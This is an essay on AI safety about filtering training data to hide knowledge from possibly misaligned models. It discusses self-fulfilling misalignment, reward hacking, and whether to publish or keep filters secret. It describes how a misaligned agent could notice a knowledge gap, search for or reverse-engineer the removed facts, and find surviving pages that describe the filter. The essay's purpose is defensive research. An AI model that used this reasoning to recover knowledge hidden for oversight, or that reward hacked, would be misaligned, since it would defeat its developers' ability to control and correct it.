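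Evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, where training on text about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned, is still limited. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the idea "pretty hypothetical". In experiments with models pretrained from scratch, more text about misaligned AI led to more misaligned behaviour, and later fine-tuning weakened the effect without removing it. Adding stories about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behaviour. Developers might therefore get the benefit Turner wants by adding such stories, without creating any gap for a model to notice.

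Removing every discussion of a fault could also make the fault harder to fix. One such fault is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Developers can't score every task perfectly, so a model will probably stumble on some way to do this. Some researchers worry that a model with no concept of reward hacking would be less able to recognise and correct it in its own behaviour.

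### A model that admits a gap may learn where it is

Training a model to admit that it lacks a subject, as Gu and colleagues did with forgotten biology, also teaches it to tell which questions fall inside the gap. If the training works, the model can recognize a gap it was previously unaware of.

A model that recognizes it doesn't know a subject adds almost no risk of misuse, because the person asking already knows the subject exists and learns only that this model can't help. The risk could be much greater if the model is misaligned. An agent sees no value in exploring a subject it has never thought of, but regularly saying "I don't know" about the subject gives it a chance to consider whether the answer would be useful. An agent that habitually searches whenever it doesn't know something would look up the missing subject as soon as a task touched on it.

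How much an admission reveals depends on how the model treats its other gaps. Suppose a model knows almost nothing about 1,000 subjects, of which developers removed 10 and 990 are merely rare. Training on the removed subjects alone might lead it to admit ignorance about 9 of those 10 but only 99 of the other 990. The probability that an admission concerns a removed subject would then be

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

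compared with 1% for a subject picked at random from the 1,000. If the model instead admitted ignorance about 90% of the rare subjects too, the figure would be

9 / (9 + 891) = 1%

A developer can reduce the conflict by teaching a model to be honest about everything it doesn't know, not only about what the developer removed. The model's admissions then wouldn't distinguish removed subjects from rare ones. But the clues in its other knowledge would remain.

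Another option, which Roger suggests, is to fill the gap with false facts so that the model doesn't notice anything missing. A commenter on Roger's post suggested that removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, and that a little retraining could then restore the knowledge. Synthetic text might fill the hole. Someone replying asked whether a misaligned model could notice such a hole and use it to answer questions about Harry Potter at will, and warned that replacing every fact with its opposite would be easy to reverse.

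The false facts have to be unrelated to the true ones and just as plausible. If the false answers to yes-or-no questions were always the opposite of the true ones, for example, flipping them would recover the truth. Roger lists other drawbacks: users would receive false information, people could catalogue the fabrications, and AI systems might have less reason to believe their developers' promises.

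| What the developer puts in the gap | What a user gets | What the model could learn about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Often a confident invention | Little, unless it compares its ignorance with everything else it knows |
| An admission of ignorance | An honest answer | Which subjects it lacks, if it rarely admits other gaps |
| False facts | A planted falsehood | Nothing if the facts look plausible, but possibly the truth if they follow a simple rule |

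### Later models can read about the filter

When developers publicly describe a training-data filter, later models that train on the description can learn about the filter. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's specification sheet for an open-weight model, in which the company says it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Deep Ignorance* goes further by releasing its models, data and filtering code.

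Published research gets into models and can affect what they write. In a comment on TurnTrout's post, eggsyntax quoted Anthropic's account of testing an early version of Claude 4. The model sometimes referred to details in fictional scenarios about misaligned AI from Anthropic's earlier research, including a poultry company called Jones Foods that was supposedly involved in the model's training. It had apparently learned these scenarios and mistaken them for facts about itself. A model might similarly believe that a published description of a filter applies to it, whether or not it does.

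Publishing a description of a filter aimed at misuse reveals little. A later model may learn that developers removed hazardous biology, but the description doesn't contain the biology itself, and anyone who wants to misuse the model already knew the topic. A published list of what developers hide from a possibly misaligned model reveals more, because it shows which facts they think would be useful against them. Roger's list is an example, although its categories are broad.

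Developers could filter out descriptions of the filter too. This wouldn't require an endless series of filters, because a rule against "any text about what we remove" also covers text about the rule itself. But it is hard to catch every copy. If 2,000 web pages discuss a filter and the developers catch 95% of them, the remaining 100 may be enough for a large model to learn that the filter exists. A model with a search tool would need to find only one of those pages.

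The alternative is secrecy. *Consider keeping your threat models private* addresses the objection that the main ways AI could cause harm are already described all over the internet, and finds it implausible, partly because analyses will become more realistic as AI advances. It also considers a case for publishing more. In one experiment, training Claude on documents asserting that it never reward hacks made it less likely to reward hack than a control model. Public writing might therefore help if it says that AI systems don't carry out the threats it describes.

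Other readers of TurnTrout's post worried about the effect on public debate. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a prominent statement that developers should change what goes into their models, not what people discuss, and TurnTrout added one. Martin Randall argued that if ordinary text can make a model misaligned, people need to know about the risk, and they can't learn about it unless someone writes about misaligned AI.

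Secrecy would also make filters harder to check. In the Fortune article, Stella Biderman, another *Deep Ignorance* researcher, calls the large AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Rosati and colleagues needed access to the public filtered models to show that they were easier to retrain than they had seemed. For a filter against misuse, such checking is probably worth more than hiding the topic. For a filter that hides facts about oversight, developers could publish the method and test results but give the exact list of removed material only to outside reviewers, who would keep it off the internet.
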